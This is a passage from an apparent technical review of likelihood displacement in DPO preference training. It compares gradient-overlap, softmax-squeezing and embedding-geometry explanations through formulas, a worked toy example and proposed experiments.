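With $h$ for the prompt's hidden embedding, $u_v$ for the unembedding of token $v$, and $\bar u$ for the average unembedding weighted by the model's probabilities, the analysis in Razin and colleagues gives the change in the preferred token's log-probability, per unit of $\eta d$, as

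$$\underbrace{(1-p_w+p_l)\,\|h\|^2}_{\text{from the output matrix}}+\underbrace{\langle u_w-\bar u,\;u_w-u_l\rangle}_{\text{from the hidden embedding}}$$

The part from the output matrix is never negative, and it is the only part left when the hidden states are frozen. The preferred token's probability therefore can't fall in that case, which Razin and colleagues also prove under gradient flow. With frozen hidden states, this is true for steps of any size, because the update raises only the preferred token's logit.

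The part from the hidden embedding can have either sign. In the two-parameter model, where the parameters act as the hidden embedding, it is −1. Suppose we also train the output matrix and add fixed offsets to the logits so that each answer still starts with a probability of one third. The total is then $\|h\|^2 - 1$, so the preferred answer's probability falls when $\|h\|^2$ is 0.5 (a total of −0.5) and rises when it is 2 (a total of +1).

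Whether a one-token pair fails depends on the size of the hidden embedding relative to the geometry of the unembeddings. The formula isn't enough to determine this for a real model, because it treats the hidden embedding as directly trainable. In a transformer, the embedding changes only when the weights in earlier layers change, and it may change faster or slower than the formula predicts.

An experimenter could test the explanation by repeating the run that prefers "No" to "Never", using only that prompt and training only the output matrix. The probability of "No" should then never fall. A second run would freeze the output matrix and train everything else, which removes the part of the update that always pushes "No" up. LoRA finetuning often freezes the output matrix too, so if the explanation is right, training on one-token pairs with LoRA should be especially likely to lower the probability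 of the preferred token.

### Comparing the three accounts

There are now three explanations for why preferred responses become less likely: overlapping gradients, squeezing through the softmax, and embedding geometry. They address partly different questions.

More than the other accounts, the gradient account describes how probabilities change rather than why. For a small, plain DPO step on one pair, its condition for when a response's probability falls is correct whatever the underlying cause. The account doesn't explain why the gradients overlap, and it can be used to predict which responses gain probability only after a score vector has been computed for each candidate response.

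Embedding geometry gives a reason for the overlap. In the simplified network, the formulas of Razin and colleagues are the same inner products written in terms of embeddings, so the two accounts coincide. They can differ in a real network only because of what the simplification leaves out.

Squeezing is harder to reconcile with the other two. Razin and colleagues object that it can't fully explain the fall, because the preferred token never loses probability in the linear, one-token model for which Ren and Sutherland proved the effect. Ren and Sutherland reply that the two papers' conclusions mostly agree and that the remaining difference isn't a contradiction, but they leave the detailed analysis to future work.

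The objection is correct for one-token responses. In longer responses, squeezing could still contribute after the first difference, but only through the kernel, so its contribution would again depend on the inner product of the gradients.

| | Overlapping gradients | Squeezing | Embedding geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs most at risk | Inner product larger than $\|s_w\|^2$ | Very unlikely dispreferred response, peaky predictions | High CHES score |
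| One-token pairs | Can fall if hidden states move | No fall from squeezing alone | Can fall if hidden states move |
| Where probability goes | Responses whose score vectors point along the step | The token that was already most likely | For one-token pairs, tokens whose unembeddings point along $u_w-u_l$ |

The disagreement is clearest in where the probability goes. We can add a fourth answer, D, with an unembedding of $(0,0)$ to the two-parameter model, and use fixed offsets to set the starting probabilities to 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.6 for D. A DPO step with A as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one, which moves the parameters by $(-0.01,-0.01)$, changes the log-probabilities as follows.

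| Answer | Starting probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.2 | −0.009 |
| B (dispreferred) | 0.1 | −0.029 |
| C | 0.1 | +0.041 |
| D | 0.6 | +0.001 |

Nearly all the freed probability goes to C, which was one of the least likely answers. If we instead push B down through the softmax alone, D gains and C loses. We can make the same comparison in a real model by recording the probability of every token before the step, then checking whether the gains follow the starting probabilities or the alignment with $u_w-u_l$. When a model learns to prefer "No" to "Never", the gain for "Yes" seems to come from geometry, but it would be weaker evidence for this if "Yes" was already the most likely alternative.

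Longer responses need a different test, because Razin and colleagues could not determine in general which kinds of response should gain probability. An experimenter could sort preference pairs into four groups, by whether the CHES score is high or low and whether the dispreferred response is likely or unlikely, while keeping lengths similar across groups. If squeezing is the main cause, the probability of preferred responses should fall most in the groups with unlikely dispreferred responses, whatever the CHES score, whereas the CHES score should matter more if the main cause is embedding geometry.

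Computing the exact inner products for the same pairs would complete the test. Once we know these products, neither likelihood nor the CHES score should improve the prediction for a small, plain gradient step on one pair. If either still improves predictions over a long training run, it must be because it helps predict how the score vectors will change.

Existing results don't settle the matter. In Cai and colleagues' coding experiments, the likelihood of preferred responses fell by almost the same amount whether the dispreferred programs were the most likely or the least likely ones, which doesn't fit a simple version of squeezing. In favor of squeezing, Ren and Sutherland found that the total probability of all tokens except the most likely one changed faster during DPO than during SFT. However, part of their curve is extrapolated because the values became too small for the computer to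 represent.

### From log-probabilities to behaviour

The probability of a one-token answer is how often the model gives that answer. A long answer's log-probability covers only one exact wording, so even if training changes it, the model may express the same content in other words as often as before.

A fall can therefore be harmless. Razin and colleagues note that DPO and similar methods have often made models better at following instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting. They studied refusals partly because those answers are easy to sort into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Even there, the result depended on the data. When they trained on human-labeled pairs of responses from a varied set of models, for the same kind of unsafe prompt, the preferred responses became more likely and refusals did not drop.

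Sometimes it isn't clear that the preferred response should become more likely. Yuan and colleagues give the example of pairs sampled from a model still in training. The preferred response is then only the better of two attempts, and it might be better for both to become less likely.

Mathematics is different because few answers are correct. Several groups have seen mathematics and reasoning scores drop after DPO, and Razin and colleagues count these drops as cases of harmful displacement. This is plausible, but a lower score doesn't show where the probability went. To find out, a developer has to sample answers before and after training, grade them, and compare the results with the log-probabilities of the preferred responses. If the log-probabilities fall but the share of good answers holds steady, the fall may not need fixing.

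Model size also limits the evidence. Most of the experiments that measured these log-probabilities used models with at most about 8 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues measured them in a 14-billion-parameter model, and those of the preferred responses fell there too. The experiments with 72-billion-parameter models by Cai and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues mainly compared benchmark scores, which can't confirm the mechanism.

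The split into two forces is exact for models of any size, but the cosines between score vectors, the range of safe step sizes and the stability of the kernel may all change as models grow. Ren and Sutherland say that their framework doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the framework assumes fixed responses that the model reads token by token. Deng and colleagues' one-step test on GRPO gets around this by holding the sampled responses fixed while measuring the effect of a single update.
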